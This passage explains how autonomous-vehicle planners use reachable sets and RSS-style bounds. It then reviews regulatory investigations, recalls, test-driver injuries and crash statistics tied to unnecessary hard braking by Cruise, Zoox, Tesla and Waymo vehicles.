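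Reachable sets apply the same idea to whole scenes. The software calculates every position a road user could reach within set limits on speed and acceleration. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 6 and 26 metres further on after two seconds, and between 6 and 44 metres after three. Because the sets grow fast, the planner usually checks only a short stretch of the intended path, followed by a stop in a safe place. If the planner can't find a new safe plan in the next cycle, the car makes the stop that was already checked.

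The case for this approach is strong. Small collision probabilities are very hard to verify, whereas a bound on braking is a physical assumption that a regulator can read and dispute. The approach also rules out probability dilution. The rules can prevent some freezing, because they let the car assume that an oncoming driver will stay in lane. They also work as an independent check on any planner, including an end-to-end network that nobody can inspect.

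But choosing the bounds still requires engineers to judge probabilities. If they can count on the rear car braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the gap in the example shrinks from 38 metres to 20. To choose a reasonable figure, they have to look at how often brakes, tyres and wet roads keep a car from reaching it. The rule then gives equal weight to every case inside the bound and treats any case outside it as impossible. Xing and colleagues note that planning for every possibility often leads to overly conservative trajectories, particularly when the range of possibilities is large or hard to define. In busy traffic, another driver will probably move into a 38-metre gap, and the car will have to fall back to restore it.

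Blame is also a poor measure of risk. If a driver runs a red light and hits another car, that driver is at fault, but the people in the other car still get hurt. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid a crash where it can do so without causing another. But it makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, so its following rule gives the ego vehicle little reason to avoid braking unnecessarily. Neither method helps if the perception software misses a road user or reports one that isn't there.

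A planner can use fixed bounds to rule out clearly dangerous manoeuvres, then use probabilities to choose among the rest. Aurora and Waymo already combine fixed checks with learned planning, Aurora through its invariants and Waymo through its validation layer.

### Unnecessary braking on public roads

US regulators have investigated several companies over cars that braked too hard. In *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, reviewed 7,632 hard-braking events in Cruise's driverless cars. It selected the events by measures such as deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate, so the total doesn't show how often Cruise's software was too cautious. NHTSA found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

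Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles in August 2024. It named three possible causes of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind: the software could wrongly predict that road user's path, the sensors could lose precision at close range, or the car could react to a supposed danger ahead. Neither document gives the share of crashes that involved wrong predictions. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

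NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links hard braking by Zoox's cars to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox describes two of them, both from April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake ran into the back of the car. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind a test car and crossed from left to right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

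Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, though its preliminary view had been that neither problem was a defect. The crash behind its recall over an "inaccurately confident prediction", described earlier, happened a month later. Zoox needed better forecasts in particular situations, because a general increase in caution might have helped with the second problem but made the first one worse.

Unexpected braking doesn't always create much danger. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), NHTSA closed an investigation into nearly 695,000 Teslas with driver assistance after finding a low safety risk. The braking generally didn't create a significant risk of a rear-end collision, and complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Human drivers could override the brakes in these cars, so the finding doesn't directly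 apply to robotaxis.

People inside the car can get hurt even without a crash. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch reviewed injury records that companies had filed with the US workplace safety agency. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the review found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that eleven of the injuries were at a contractor that employs Waymo's testers, and that one driver couldn't work for more than 150 days. The records are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

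The reports describe braking for road debris that wasn't there, which is a perception error, and sudden shutdowns of the whole driving system. They don't attribute these stops to uncertain forecasts. One Waymo test driver took 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path, and that stop may well have been necessary. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for millions of miles of testing.

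Crash records suggest that unnecessary braking causes few of the rear-end collisions involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of those 48. Another 13 were collisions with a moving Waymo, and in six the Waymo was giving way to someone. The article found a couple of possible cases of braking for no reason.

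It also concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a motorway it wasn't allowed to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. More than two minutes later, a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Better forecasts of other road users would not have prevented the routing error, but the case shows that stopping by default can be dangerous.

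Despite such cases, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's own comparison, which covers about 171 million miles to the end of 2025 and counts crashes regardless of fault, shows a similar reduction in injury crashes, 82%.

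These totals include crashes in which someone hit a Waymo that had braked, so they already count any harm from excess caution in those crashes. They don't show whether a less cautious Waymo would be even safer, but Understanding AI's count gives a rough limit on how much gentler braking could help. If excess caution had caused all 19 rear-end crashes in which the Waymo was moving or giving way, eliminating them would cut Waymo's serious crashes by 24%. The reduction would be smaller if the braking had also prevented other serious crashes.
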